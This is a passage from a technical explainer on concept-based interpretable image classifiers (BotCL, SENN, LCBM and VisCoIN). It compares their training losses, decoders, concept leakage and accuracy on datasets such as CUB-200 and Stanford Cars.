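In the first, L_R is a reconstruction loss. A decoder receives only the K activations, and the loss is the squared difference between its output and the original image. In the second, L_R is a contrastive loss, which compares the activations of pairs of images. Wang and colleagues first rescale each activation so that an absent concept counts as −1 instead of 0. They multiply the two images' values concept by concept and add up the products, which gives a high total when the same concepts are present in both. If the images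 belong to the same class, the loss is −log σ(total), where σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If they belong to different classes, it is −log(1 − σ(total)). With four concepts, the loss works out as follows, leaving aside a weight that balances the two kinds of pair:

| Activations of the two images | Total | Loss if same class | Loss if different classes |
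|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,0,0) and (1,1,0,0) | 4 | 0.02 | 4.02 |
| (1,1,0,0) and (1,0,1,0) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| (1,1,0,0) and (0,0,1,1) | −4 | 4.02 | 0.02 |

The contrastive loss is lowest when all photographs of a species have identical activations, but a decoder can only reconstruct two photographs differently if their activations differ.

### How the two versions compare

Wang and colleagues tested both versions on MNIST, CUB-200, the first 200 classes of ImageNet, and a synthetic collection of computer-drawn shapes. Five of the shapes determine which of 15 labels apply to an image, and ten others are distractors. All accuracies are in percent:

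| Dataset | Concepts | BotCL with reconstruction | BotCL with contrastive loss | SENN | Ordinary classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 | 98.3 | 98.0 | 98.5 | 98.8 |
| CUB-200 | 50 | 69.3 | 74.0 | 64.2 | 73.1 |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 50 | 72.0 | 79.5 | 67.3 | 78.6 |
| Synthetic shapes | 15 | 78.5 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 99.9 |

Reconstruction is marginally better on digits and clearly worse on everything else. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reconstruction, because switching to the contrastive loss removes the requirement to rebuild pixels and also adds a second use of the class labels. Testing a version of BotCL with neither loss would separate the two effects. In the closest available test, Wang and colleagues varied the strength of the contrastive loss. Increasing it almost always raised accuracy, most of all on the birds and the synthetic shapes. Some of the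 gap on those two datasets therefore probably comes from the benefit of the contrastive loss rather than harm from reconstruction.

The decoder produced useful pictures on MNIST. For a handwritten 9, one active concept corresponded to the lower end of the vertical stroke. When Wang and colleagues set it to zero and decoded again, the result looked like a 0. Another concept, active for the digit 7, seemed to mark a gap where a further stroke would have closed a loop. Setting it to zero made the loop appear and turned the 7 into something like a 9. The *Supplementary Materials of Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023) shows the same change across many sevens. It would have been hard to guess from the top-activating training images alone that a concept stood for something missing.

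The contrastive version used for birds has no decoder, so it can't turn concepts into images. Instead, the researchers searched the dataset for the photographs whose activations were most similar to those of a yellow-headed blackbird. Setting the yellow-head concept to zero brought more black-headed birds into the top eight, while setting the feet concept to zero left the top eight unchanged. This method finds real photographs that the concept helps to separate, but the viewer still has to work out what they have in common.

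### What fifty yes-or-no concepts can specify

Fifty binary concepts can form 2⁵⁰ different patterns, so they hold at most 50 bits of information. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, with three 8-bit values per pixel, takes 224 × 224 × 3 × 8 = 1,204,224 bits, about 24,000 times as many. A photograph contains less information than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to be alike, so it can be compressed. But even compressed a hundredfold, the image would take about 12,000 bits.

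BotCL's activations aren't exactly binary, and they hold a little more information than this count includes. Wang and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they pushed the activations harder towards 0 and 1, which they attribute to losing details such as the area a concept covers. But even 50 ordinary 32-bit numbers would hold only 1,600 bits.

The shortage doesn't prevent a decoder from memorising its training images. Fifty binary concepts can form about a million billion patterns, more than enough to give each of the 11,788 bird photographs its own. But the decoder can't rebuild the details of a new photograph from a pattern that doesn't contain them.

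If several images have the same concept activations, the decoder must return the same picture for all of them. Take two images of two pixels each, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let the decoder return (a, b). The total squared error is

(1 − a)² + b² + a² + (1 − b)²

which is smallest when a and b are both 0.5. The error is then 1. If the decoder returned one of the two originals, the error would be 0 for that image and 2 for the other, which is worse in total. Training therefore leads to (0.5, 0.5), a uniform grey that resembles neither image. The same holds for any number of images: under squared error, the best picture for a given set of activations is the average of all the images that share it. This is why the outputs blur.

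Averaging blurs digits only a little. Only eight of BotCL's 20 MNIST concepts became active, according to the supplementary materials. If those eight were binary, they could form 256 patterns for 60,000 training digits, or about one pattern for every 234 digits. The average of 234 similar sevens still looks like a seven, but the average of a bird facing left and a bird facing right has a faint head at each end. This difficulty comes from more varied scenes, so it would remain even if every bird photograph were shrunk to the size of a digit.

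Squared error also gives every pixel equal weight, whether or not it matters for the class. Suppose the red eye of a cowbird covers 5 by 5 pixels of a 224-by-224 photograph. Getting every pixel of the eye completely wrong adds as much error as getting the brightness of the whole picture wrong by 2.2%. A decoder for photographs can therefore reduce its error much more by matching the background than by matching the eye. In MNIST, a stroke that separates one digit from another might cover a far larger share of the image, 30 of its 784 pixels.

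### Does reconstruction depend on fixed positions?

To explain their results, Wang and colleagues argue that reconstruction helps when visual features are strongly tied to one place, as in MNIST, where a 7 almost always has its sharp angle at the top right. Objects in natural photographs can be anywhere, so a list of the concepts present is not enough to rebuild the picture.

Suppose one white square fills a single cell of a black 7-by-7 grid, and a concept correctly indicates that the square is present. If the square is always in the same cell, the decoder can draw it in place, and the error falls from 1 to 0. If the square is equally likely to be in any of the 49 cells, the decoder can do no better than paint every cell with a brightness of 1/49, and the error falls only to 48/49. The concept is equally accurate in both cases, but it lowers the reconstruction loss by only 1/49 as much in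 the second.

The synthetic shapes are built much like this. The program drawing them puts each shape in a cell of a 7-by-7 grid and picks one of seven colours at random. Reconstruction did worst on these images, 21 points behind the contrastive loss, even though they are simple and have only 15 labels. They have the same resolution as the bird photographs and far fewer classes, so neither resolution nor the number of classes can explain the result.

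The shapes' colours are random as well as their positions, and so is the presence of the ten distractors, which the decoder must draw although they don't affect the label. With 49 cells and seven colours, each shape has 343 possible versions, and a concept that indicates only the shape's presence doesn't specify which one to draw. Wang and colleagues didn't vary position and colour separately, for instance by keeping the shapes in place and changing only their colours, so their results don't isolate the effect of position.

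Later results suggest that fixed positions aren't enough. In *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models*, De Santis, Bich and colleagues trained BotCL on MNIST again, this time to decide whether a digit was even or odd. The digits were in their usual places, but the reconstruction version reached only 88.1%, with large differences between runs, while the contrastive version reached 98.0%. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because De Santis and colleagues were comparing BotCL with their own system and used ten concepts instead of 20 and a larger network. Still, if position were the only factor, we wouldn't expect a gap of about ten points.

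SENN also has a reconstruction loss, yet it scored 98.4% on the synthetic shapes, compared with 78.5% for BotCL with reconstruction. This is probably because information about the shapes reached the prediction through SENN's changing weights, as FLINT's shuffling test suggested for other images. SENN's reconstruction loss may also have been weaker. Reconstruction appears to reduce accuracy mainly when the decoder and the classifier have to share the same few numbers, and when much of the picture (position, colour, background) is unrelated to the class.

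### More classes

Comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 comes closest to isolating the effect of the number of classes, because both have 60,000 photographs of the same small size. In tests by De Santis and colleagues, an ordinary classifier's accuracy fell from 81.5% on CIFAR-10 to 59.5% on CIFAR-100. Contrastive BotCL fell from 77.1% to 33.7%, and BotCL with reconstruction fell from 67.3% to 7.5%. The reconstruction version also scored low on two datasets with 200 classes, with 6.6% on a reduced version of ImageNet and 20.1% on CUB-200.

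More classes therefore hurt both versions, but they hurt the one with a decoder much more. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training photographs per class, which accounts for some of the drop. A score of 7.5% is so low that training may have failed. Wang and colleagues got 69.3% on the birds with the reconstruction version, using fewer concepts, so the outcome evidently depends heavily on how the system is trained.

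Wang and colleagues report that BotCL with 50 concepts performed about as well as an ordinary ResNet on subsets of ImageNet with fewer than 200 classes, but worse on larger ones. They recommend it for small and medium-sized tasks. They apparently tested the contrastive version, which doesn't reconstruct pixels, so a decoder can't have caused the decline.

The contrastive loss on pairs from different classes can't be pushed as low when there are more classes. If each of n classes has its own pattern of K concepts, rescaled to values between −1 and 1, the squared length of the sum of all the patterns can't be negative, so the dot product of two different classes' patterns must average at least −K/(n − 1). With 50 concepts, that limit is about −5.6 for ten classes, −1.0 for 50 and −0.25 for 200, which means the average loss on these pairs is at least 0.004, 0.31 and 0.58 respectively. A pair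 with unrelated patterns has a loss of 0.69, so at 200 classes even the best possible patterns score only slightly better than unrelated ones. Wang and colleagues don't offer this as the cause of the decline, and a classifier can still separate patterns that are merely different.

"Discovering the Visual Concepts of Image Classifiers Without Labels and Decoding Them into Images" suggests using more concepts. In its supplementary materials, accuracy was highest with 100 concepts on MNIST, 150 on CUB-200 and 100 on ImageNet, but training failed with 300 or more. The CUB-200 and ImageNet tests used only 50 classes each, so this doesn't establish that more concepts would prevent the decline above 200 classes. The best results in those two tests used two or three concepts per class. At that ratio, 200 classes would need 400 to 600 concepts, a range in which training failed. The number needed may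 not grow in proportion, though, since classes can share concepts.

### More pixels

Extra pixels make less difference to what the concepts have to represent. An MNIST digit enlarged to 224 by 224 has 64 times as many pixels but no new content. Higher resolution does require more computation, which affects SENN more than the other systems.

The computational burden comes from the Jacobian in SENN's stability loss. For 20 concepts on MNIST, this matrix has 20 × 784 = 15,680 entries per image. For 256 concepts and a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels, the dimensions of the cowbird system, it would have 256 × 196,608, or about 50 million entries. That is 3,200 times as many, and they would take up about 200 megabytes.

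Software doesn't have to store the whole Jacobian, because the loss only uses its product with the weights. That product can be computed directly, with one backward pass through the concept encoder per class. But with 200 species, that means 200 backward passes for each photograph, and training then has to differentiate the result again. More pixels and more classes both increase the computation.

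Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola left image datasets larger than MNIST and CIFAR-10 to future work. Wang and colleagues list SENN at 64.2% on CUB-200 and 67.3% on ImageNet, but don't explain how they ran it. They could have weakened the stability loss, dropped it or only approximated it, so their figures are poor evidence that the original SENN can handle photographs of this size. The Jacobian also doesn't involve the decoder. A reconstruction loss compares each pixel of the output with the original once, so it remains practical at much higher resolutions.

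### A reply from 2025: give each concept a vector

De Santis and colleagues argue that a single number per concept holds too little information, especially when a system should use few concepts so that people can follow its explanations. They built the Learnable Concept-Based Model (LCBM), which gives each concept a score of 0 or 1 to indicate whether it is present and a vector of 128 numbers to describe the form it takes. For the concept "vehicle", for example, the vector might describe the vehicle's colour and size.

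The system starts from a fixed, pretrained network that summarises the image. For each concept j, a small network turns that summary into the vector vⱼ. The concept also has a prototype pⱼ, a learned vector of the same length. The probability that the concept is present is

πⱼ = σ(vⱼ · pⱼ)

which is high when the two vectors point in similar directions. During training, LCBM draws the score sⱼ at random, as 1 with probability πⱼ and 0 otherwise.

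The training loss comes from a probabilistic model in which the concepts c give rise to both the image x and its label y. Ideally, training would maximise the probability of the images and labels together, but calculating it would mean adding up every possible combination of concepts. De Santis and colleagues therefore maximise a quantity that can never exceed its logarithm, known as the evidence lower bound:

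E[log p(x|c)] + E[log p(y|c)] − KL(q(c|x) ‖ p(c))

Here E is an average over the concepts the encoder draws for the image. The first term rewards good reconstructions. The model assumes pixel errors follow a normal distribution, so this amounts to minimising squared error, and the decoder still averages over whatever the vectors leave out. The second term rewards correct classification. In the third, q(c|x) is the encoder's estimate of which concepts are present, and p(c) is a prior, a fixed assumption about how often a concept should occur. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the estimate differs from the prior.

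De Santis and colleagues average the probabilities over a batch of images before the third term compares them with the prior. Suppose the prior is 0.2 and a concept is present in exactly one of five images. The correct probabilities are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which average 0.2, so there is no penalty. If the term were applied to each image separately, the average penalty for these correct probabilities would be 0.50, while an encoder that gave every image a probability of 0.2 would have no penalty, even though its output wouldn't distinguish the images. Averaging over the batch doesn't penalize that uninformative output either, so the other two terms have to rule it out.

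The prediction is a weighted sum of the scores, but the weights aren't fixed. A network for each class computes the weight of a concept from that concept's vector:

score for class i = Σⱼ wᵢ(vⱼ) sⱼ

As in SENN, the same concept can have a large weight in one image and a small one in another, but here the weight depends only on the concept's own vector. With 30 concepts, the decoder gets up to 3,840 numbers from the vectors of the active concepts, while BotCL's decoder would get 30.

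De Santis and colleagues tested LCBM on seven datasets, none with more than 200 classes. The largest was Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 training photographs of 64 by 64 pixels in 200 classes. In MNIST Addition, each picture shows two digits and the label is their sum. These are the accuracies on five of the datasets, in percent, with a ResNet18 as the pretrained network:

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | SENN | BotCL with contrastive loss | LCBM | Ordinary classifier |
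|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST Addition | 19 | 10 | 59.6 | 44.8 | 75.4 | 73.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 15 | 75.6 | 77.1 | 81.3 | 81.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 20 | 43.5 | 33.7 | 57.9 | 59.5 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 200 | 30 | 38.2 | 33.6 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 112 | 44.8 | 51.1 | 60.5 | 68.0 |

The paper says LCBM loses no more than one or two points of accuracy relative to an ordinary classifier, but on the bird images it loses 7.4. With a stronger pretrained network, a vision transformer, that gap shrank to 0.6 points. Otherwise, LCBM comes close to the ordinary classifier even with far fewer concepts than classes, which neither BotCL nor SENN did.

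LCBM's concepts also matched human categories better. On the even-or-odd task, each of its ten concepts came to represent one digit, although the training labels didn't identify the digits. In a study with 72 participants, people's accuracy at spotting the odd one out among a concept's images was up to 25 percentage points higher for LCBM than for BotCL. The match with human labels was weaker on more complicated data. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, LCBM scored 0.88 on even-or-odd digits, 0.60 on CIFAR-100 and 0.55 on the birds.

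Several of the concepts reflect the background. On CIFAR-10, one groups animals and objects on dark backgrounds, and another groups animals on light ones. On the bird dataset, one covers trunks and trees. A squared-error decoder probably encourages such concepts, since backgrounds fill so much of a picture. On CIFAR-100, the truck concept was wrongly active in a photograph of a turtle, although it counted as evidence against the turtle class.

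LCBM also rebuilt images more accurately, with a mean squared error on Tiny ImageNet of 0.72, against 1.10 for SENN and 1.35 for BotCL, but it tied with SENN on the birds at 0.05. Errors are much smaller on the birds than on the digits, which suggests a difference in scale, so the figures are comparable only within a dataset. Squared error also favours blur, so it doesn't measure whether the pictures are recognisable. De Santis and colleagues concede that their decoder, five layers that enlarge a small grid into an image, has difficulty turning the concepts into pictures. To explain a concept, they show the training images that activate it most.

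### Concept leakage

A person who reads LCBM's explanation sees which concepts are present and how much each one matters, but not the vector of 128 numbers for each concept. If that vector contains information about the class beyond what the concept appears to mean, the result is concept leakage. The survey *What's in the Bottle* (2026) describes a concept bottleneck model as one whose final output is "based solely on these concepts". LCBM fits that description only if the vector is considered part of the concept.

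Suppose that a "wing" concept is present in photographs of two birds, a cowbird and a junco, with a score of 1 in both. The concept's weight for the cowbird class might be 4 in the first photograph and −2 in the second, because the concept's vectors differ. The vectors might reflect a difference in wing colour, which a person could check by looking. But they might also encode the species, in which case the explanation would attribute the decision to the wing when it depended on something else.

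LCBM's vectors seem to contain much of the information it uses to classify images. One Tiny ImageNet concept covers large mammals such as bison and bears, so its presence alone can't distinguish a bison from a bear. The other 29 concepts might, but similarly broad ones, such as flowers and plants or long, slender objects, would be little help. Yet LCBM classifies these photographs as accurately as a network without concepts. In a separate test on two datasets, longer vectors gave higher accuracy until the gains levelled off. The extra numbers must therefore have helped the classifier, but the test doesn't show whether they encoded visible details such as colour or a hidden code for the class.

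De Santis and colleagues cite a test in which they switched concepts on and off at random. Accuracy dropped sharply on five of the seven datasets and barely changed on the other two, the even-or-odd digits and a set of skin images. So the predictions depend on which concepts are present for most of the datasets. But switching a concept off sets its score to zero, which also removes its vector, so the test can't separate the effect of the score from the effect of the vector.

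A better test would keep every score as it is and replace each active concept's vector with the concept's prototype. The weights would then be the same for every image, and the prediction would depend only on which concepts were present, as in BotCL. If accuracy on Tiny ImageNet stayed near 58%, the prediction would not depend on the additional detail. If it fell to around BotCL's 34%, most of LCBM's advantage would come from information that the explanation doesn't show. De Santis and colleagues use prototypes this way when they switch on an absent concept, but they don't report the result for concepts that are already active.

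This kind of leakage can occur in LCBM because the classifier and the decoder receive the same vectors. The cowbird system avoids that route by sending its supporting numbers only to the image generator. A small network converts the concepts into the generator's input, so Parekh and colleagues can choose the number of concepts to suit the classification task, whichever pretrained generator they use.

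## How can a pretrained image generator serve as the decoder?

The cowbird system is called VisCoIN, short for "Visualizable Concept-based Interpretable Network". To the three usual aims of output fidelity, reconstruction and sparsity, Parekh and colleagues added viewability, which means that a person should be able to recognise the original photograph in the decoded picture and see what changes when one concept changes. Decoders trained from scratch fall short of this on bird photographs, so VisCoIN uses a decoder pretrained to generate images of birds.

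The decoder is the generator from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. The generator turns a vector of numbers into a picture, and the discriminator is trained to distinguish those pictures from real photographs. After training, the generator can turn most vectors from its latent space into a plausible picture of a bird, with sharp feathers and a believable branch. Because its weights already contain what feathers generally look like, the concepts only have to specify which bird to draw.

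The concepts still contain far less information than the photograph. With an ordinary decoder, a viewer can see from the blur that something is missing. A pretrained generator returns one sharp image of a bird, so the viewer cannot tell which details came from the photograph and which the generator added because they are typical of birds.

### From photograph to concepts to picture

The generator in the main experiments is StyleGAN2-ADA, a GAN designed for training on limited data. VisCoIN feeds it 14 latent vectors, which control successive stages of the drawing from coarse layout to fine texture. At 512 numbers each, that makes 7,168 numbers for a picture with 196,608 colour values. The computation has five steps:

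1. The frozen classifier f, a ResNet50, processes the photograph, and VisCoIN takes the activations of three hidden layers. FLINT used two layers near the output. Parekh and colleagues added an earlier one, with a finer 32-by-32 grid of positions, to improve reconstruction.
2. The concept network Ψ brings the three sets of activations to a common 8-by-8 grid, stacks them, and reduces them to a 3-by-3 grid for each concept. With 256 concepts, this gives Φ(x) 2,304 numbers.
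3. The predictor Θ keeps the largest value in each grid and makes the prediction g(x) from these 256 values.
4. The concept translator Ω turns Φ(x) into latent vectors. It consists of 14 linear layers, one per vector. Nine of them take the concepts as input. The other five take a support code S(x), a second set of 2,304 numbers that Ψ computes in a separate branch.
5. The frozen generator G draws the picture x′ = G(Ω(Φ(x), S(x))).

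Only Ψ, Θ and Ω change during training. The prediction is complete after step 3, so the generator affects it only indirectly, through training. Errors in the generated image pass back through the fixed generator and adjust the concepts.

The translator receives all nine values of each concept's grid. These values record roughly where in the photograph the concept is active, so the translator can use them to place the red eye on the left or the right. BotCL's decoder had no information about position. The predictor receives only the largest value from each grid, so two birds with the same peak activations get the same prediction even if their grids, and therefore their pictures, differ.

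A simpler design omits the translator and feeds the concepts directly to the generator. Parekh and colleagues tried this on the bird images. Accuracy hardly changed (79.24% against 79.44%), but LPIPS worsened from 0.545 to 0.572, and the concepts were no longer sparse, because a generator's latent vectors normally have few zeros. The dictionary also had to be as large as the latent space.

### The training loss

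The loss is the sum of eight terms. In the table, CE stands for cross-entropy, which is low when two sets of class probabilities agree. The set of latent vectors for an image is w, and the generator's average latent vector is w̄. A weight of 1 means the term has no adjustable weight.

| Term | What it penalises | Weight for faces | Birds | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CE(g(x), f(x)) | Predictions that differ from the classifier's | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
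| ‖x′ − x‖² | Squared pixel differences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ‖x′ − x‖₁ | Absolute pixel differences | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| LPIPS(x′, x) | Perceptual differences | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| CE(f(x′), f(x)) | Pictures that the classifier assigns to another class | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
| ‖Φ(x)‖₁ | Large or numerous activations | 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| L_orth | Concepts computed from the same features | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ‖w − w̄‖² | Latent vectors far from the average | 1 | 1 | 1 |

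Comparing the weights directly doesn't show which terms matter most, because the terms have different natural sizes. Changing a weight and seeing how the results change is more informative. For instance, when Parekh and colleagues cut the output fidelity weight on the birds from 0.5 to 0.1, accuracy fell to 76.9%.

The two pixel terms, squared error and absolute error, lead to different outputs when a pixel's value is uncertain. Suppose three photographs share the same concept activations, and one pixel is black (0) in two of them and white (1) in the third. Squared error is smallest at the mean, a grey of 0.33. Absolute error is smallest at the median, 0, which is the value in most of the photographs rather than a blend. LPIPS adds a penalty for losing texture, which barely affects pixel errors. Parekh and colleagues gave it a weight of 3 because smaller weights produced pictures less like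 the originals, and weights above 4 sometimes made training unstable.

The fifth term, which uses the classifier to check the decoded picture, is the main reason the pictures change with the concepts that matter for the prediction.

To encourage sparsity, VisCoIN penalises only the sum of the activations and drops FLINT's entropy terms, so its explanations include more concepts. On the birds, an average of 6.1 concepts per species have at least half the relevance of the strongest concept, against 3.4 for FLINT. For concepts with at least a fifth of the strongest one's relevance, the averages are 27.1 and 10.2. Parekh and colleagues accepted longer explanations to get better pictures and to keep the concepts from turning into class scores. On the faces, which are easier to reconstruct, they could use a sparsity weight ten times as high.

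In the last layer of the concept network, each concept has a list of weights on the incoming feature maps. The orthogonality term, L_orth, penalises pairs of concepts whose lists point in similar directions. Without it, several of the most important concepts for a species more often captured the same feature, and LPIPS worsened slightly, to 0.556. But the term doesn't apply to the translator, so two concepts computed from different features can still change the picture in the same way.

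The last term keeps the latent vectors near the average of the vectors the generator was trained on. Those vectors clustered around the average, so the generator's output becomes unreliable far from it. The average vector produces a picture of a typical bird, so the term also pulls each reconstruction towards that bird. This is one way a reconstruction can gain details that were not in the photograph.

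Each training batch combines eight real photographs with eight images that the generator produces from random vectors. The generated images need no labels, since g learns from the classifier's output, and the generator is certain to be able to produce them. One drawback is that half of the bird images used for training are synthetic.

### Turning one concept up and down

Parekh and colleagues visualize a concept by multiplying its activation by a factor λ, leaving everything else unchanged, and generating the image again. Setting λ = 1 gives the ordinary reconstruction, λ = 0 removes the concept, and λ = 4 strongly exaggerates it. Comparing these images shows how the concept affects the generator's output.

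For a translator with a single linear layer, the change in the latent vector has a simple form. Such a layer stores one column of weights, ωₖ, for each concept, and computes

w = b + φ₁ω₁ + … + φ_Kω_K

where b is a constant vector. Multiplying φₖ by λ changes only the term for concept k, from φₖωₖ to λφₖωₖ. Subtracting the original vector cancels the constant and all the other concepts:

w(λ) − w(1) = (λ − 1)φₖωₖ

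Each concept therefore has a fixed direction in latent space, and λ sets how far to move along it. For example, if a concept has an activation of 2 and its column in a two-dimensional latent space is (0.3, −0.1), the shift at λ = 4 is (4 − 1) × 2 × (0.3, −0.1) = (1.8, −0.6). At λ = 0, which removes the concept, the shift is (−0.6, 0.2), a third as long and in the opposite direction. This is why a concept can change the picture dramatically at λ = 4 but hardly at all when it is removed.

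This method can't display a concept with an activation of zero, because multiplying zero by four gives zero. Parekh and colleagues choose photographs in which the concept is highly active, usually the ones that activate it most. Multiplying those activations by four probably gives a value higher than any real photograph produces. They found that the changes were consistent up to a factor of 3 or 4, and warn that larger factors move the latent vector too far from the average.

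The formula applies to the versions of VisCoIN with simpler generators. With StyleGAN2-ADA, each concept has a grid of nine values, and each value has its own column, so the shift is (λ − 1) times the sum of the nine values, each multiplied by its column. The shift is still proportional to λ − 1, but its direction depends on where in the photograph the concept is active. The picture doesn't change in proportion, because the generator isn't linear. Parekh and colleagues acknowledge that a straight line through latent space isn't necessarily the best path for changing one property smoothly.

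Some of the displays are easy to read. One bird concept makes a bird's upper parts a deeper blue. Car concepts enlarge the radiator grille, turn the front of the car silver, or make the headlights shine. In a classifier that sorts faces into young and old, one concept that counts towards "young" adds makeup. Someone checking the classifier would want to know this, because makeup is separate from age.

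Subtracting the picture at λ = 1 from the one at λ = 4 makes small changes easier to find. But if the concept darkens the feathers, the difference there is negative and doesn't show up as a bright region. Parekh and colleagues suggest subtracting in the opposite order or displaying the absolute difference.

VisCoIN needs one forward pass to produce each display, while FLINT's activation maximisation took 1,000 backward passes through the network for each image. VisCoIN's images also look more like photographs. For 1,200 displays per dataset, the FID between the displays and real photographs was 11.71 on the birds and 8 on the cars, compared with 26.55 and 45.72 for FLINT. A low FID means the exaggerated birds still look like birds, but it doesn't measure whether people can identify the concept.

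### Accuracy

Parekh and colleagues tested VisCoIN on three collections at 256 by 256 pixels. CelebA-HQ contains photographs of faces, which the system sorted into young and old. Stanford Cars contains photographs of 196 car models. The bird collection is CUB-200. All accuracies are in percent:

| Dataset | Classes | Concepts | Original classifier | FLINT | FLAEM | VisCoIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
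| CelebA-HQ | 2 | 64 | 87.71 | 87.25 | 88.18 | 87.71 |
| CUB-200 | 200 | 256 | 80.56 | 77.2 | 51.76 | 79.44 |
| Stanford Cars | 196 | 256 | 82.28 | 75.95 | 50.02 | 79.89 |

With two classes, all the systems do about equally well. With around 200, VisCoIN stays within 2.4 points of the classifier it explains, while FLAEM falls more than 28 points behind it. FLAEM's result is partly due to the set-up, because it ran mostly on its default settings and took its concepts from a single layer of a different network. FLINT is the better comparison, because Parekh and colleagues adapted it to use the same frozen classifier and hidden layers as VisCoIN. Its results are 2.2 points lower than VisCoIN's on the birds and 3.9 points lower on the cars.

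Even that gap can't be attributed to the generator alone, because VisCoIN also has the LPIPS term, the classifier's check on the decoded picture, a different sparsity penalty and artificial training images. Isolating the generator's effect would require training an ordinary decoder with VisCoIN's losses, which Parekh and colleagues don't report doing. Much of the accuracy probably comes from the frozen classifier's features. Cutting the bird dictionary from 256 concepts to 64 lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point, to 78.91%.

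### A convincing picture of a different bird

VisCoIN does worse than FLINT on squared error and better on the other two measures, for all three collections:

| Measure (lower is better) | Photographs | VisCoIN | FLINT | FLAEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Faces | 0.094 | 0.051 | 0.119 |
| | Birds | 0.161 | 0.113 | 0.217 |
| | Cars | 0.179 | 0.121 | 0.278 |
| LPIPS | Faces | 0.405 | 0.533 | 0.688 |
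| | Birds | 0.545 | 0.712 | 0.75 |
| | Cars | 0.488 | 0.697 | 0.734 |
| FID | Faces | 8.55 | 30.45 | 39.73 |
| | Birds | 15.85 | 53.16 | 51.15 |
| | Cars | 6.77 | 64.16 | 69.44 |

FLINT's decoder trains on squared error alone, so it is strongest on that measure. VisCoIN trains partly on LPIPS, which partly explains its lead on that metric. Neither system's loss includes FID, and VisCoIN's lead on it is very large.

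VisCoIN's pictures are still not close copies of the originals. The images have brightness values from −1 to 1. If the errors use the same scale, a mean squared error of 0.161 on the birds means that a typical colour value is off by about 0.4, a fifth of the full range, compared with about a sixth for FLINT.

The size of the dictionary shifts the balance between LPIPS and FID. Parekh and colleagues trained the bird system with four dictionary sizes, and twice more without the support code. They give no accuracy for those two:

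| Concepts | Support code | Accuracy (%) | Mean squared error | LPIPS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Yes | 79.78 | 0.156 | 0.537 | 17.27 |
| 256 | Yes | 79.44 | 0.161 | 0.545 | 15.85 |
| 128 | Yes | 79.03 | 0.183 | 0.578 | 8.64 |
| 64 | Yes | 78.91 | 0.203 | 0.624 | 6.3 |
| 512 | No | – | 0.178 | 0.568 | 13.52 |
| 256 | No | – | 0.187 | 0.584 | 9.55 |

In the first four rows, each cut in the number of concepts worsens LPIPS and improves FID. The generator's own random images have an FID of about 9.4, so as a set they look more realistic than the reconstructions made with 256 concepts. To match a particular photograph, the translator probably has to use latent vectors that were rare in the generator's training, which makes the images less realistic. With 64 concepts it can't match the photograph as closely, so the vectors stay closer to those common in training, and the result is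 a convincing picture of a somewhat different bird.

The pattern isn't perfectly regular. When Parekh and colleagues reduced the output fidelity weight to 0.1, FID improved to 9.37, but LPIPS stayed at 0.545. They don't report how much FID varies between training runs, so the differences between settings may be partly chance. They chose their settings by LPIPS, which is sensible because a realistic picture of a different bird isn't much use for explaining the original photograph.

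### What the support code draws

Parekh and colleagues introduced the support code because the concepts alone couldn't specify the latent vectors well enough. Methods designed only to reproduce a photograph with StyleGAN can choose the vectors freely, while VisCoIN's concepts must also be sparse and useful for classification. The support code doesn't have to meet either requirement and serves only to improve the picture.

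It controls the first three of the 14 latent vectors and the last two. Roughly, the first four vectors set coarse features such as the pose, the next four set medium-sized features, and the last six set fine ones. Parekh and colleagues expected the features that distinguish species to be mostly medium-sized or fine, but not the very finest, so they assigned the fourth through twelfth vectors to the concepts.

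In the table above, adding the support code to 256 concepts improves LPIPS from 0.584 to 0.545, while doubling the dictionary to 512 concepts improves it only to 0.568. Much of the benefit may come from giving the generator more information. The support code has as many numbers as the concepts, so 128 concepts with a support code give the generator 2,304 numbers, the same as 256 concepts without one. Those two versions have almost the same LPIPS, 0.578 and 0.584. At 4,608 numbers, the gap is a little wider, 0.545 with the support code and 0.568 without it.

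A VisCoIN picture's resemblance to the photograph may therefore come partly from the support code as well as from the concepts. If the decoded cowbird is in the right position, for example, the support code may be the reason. The support code can also carry class information, because it comes from the same classifier layers as the concepts and the loss rewards it when the classifier recognises the decoded picture.

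Comparing pictures made with two values of λ is more reliable. The support code is the same in both, so any difference between them must come from the concept. Parekh and colleagues also keep the support code fixed when they delete concepts to test faithfulness. But keeping it fixed hides some effects. If a concept responds to the overall shape of the body, it can't change the vectors that mostly determine that shape, so turning the concept up may change something else or very little.

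Combining the concepts from one photograph with the support code from another would directly separate the two contributions. If the concepts determine the species' appearance and the support code determines only the pose, a cowbird's concepts and a warbler's support code should produce a cowbird in the warbler's pose. Parekh and colleagues don't report such a test.

### Other generators and other classifiers

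Parekh and colleagues look for three properties in a generator. Its latent space should be small compared with the image, moving through that space should change the picture in meaningful ways, and its pictures should be high-quality and close to the dataset's photographs. Most GANs have the first two properties, as do most variational autoencoders (VAEs), which learn to compress images into a small latent space and rebuild them. Diffusion models, which make pictures by removing noise step by step, can have the first and third, but Parekh and colleagues struggled to design a translator that moves through these models' latent spaces meaningfully.

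Parekh and colleagues tried one alternative GAN on the faces, the older ProgressiveGAN, which has a single latent vector and needs no support code. Accuracy was almost the same at 87.82%. FID improved from 8.55 to 6.98, but LPIPS worsened from 0.405 to 0.453, so the more realistic set of images again resembled the inputs less. Turning up a concept also changed the faces more strongly, which helped in tests of faithfulness and consistency. They still preferred StyleGAN2-ADA because its reconstructions were closer to the originals.

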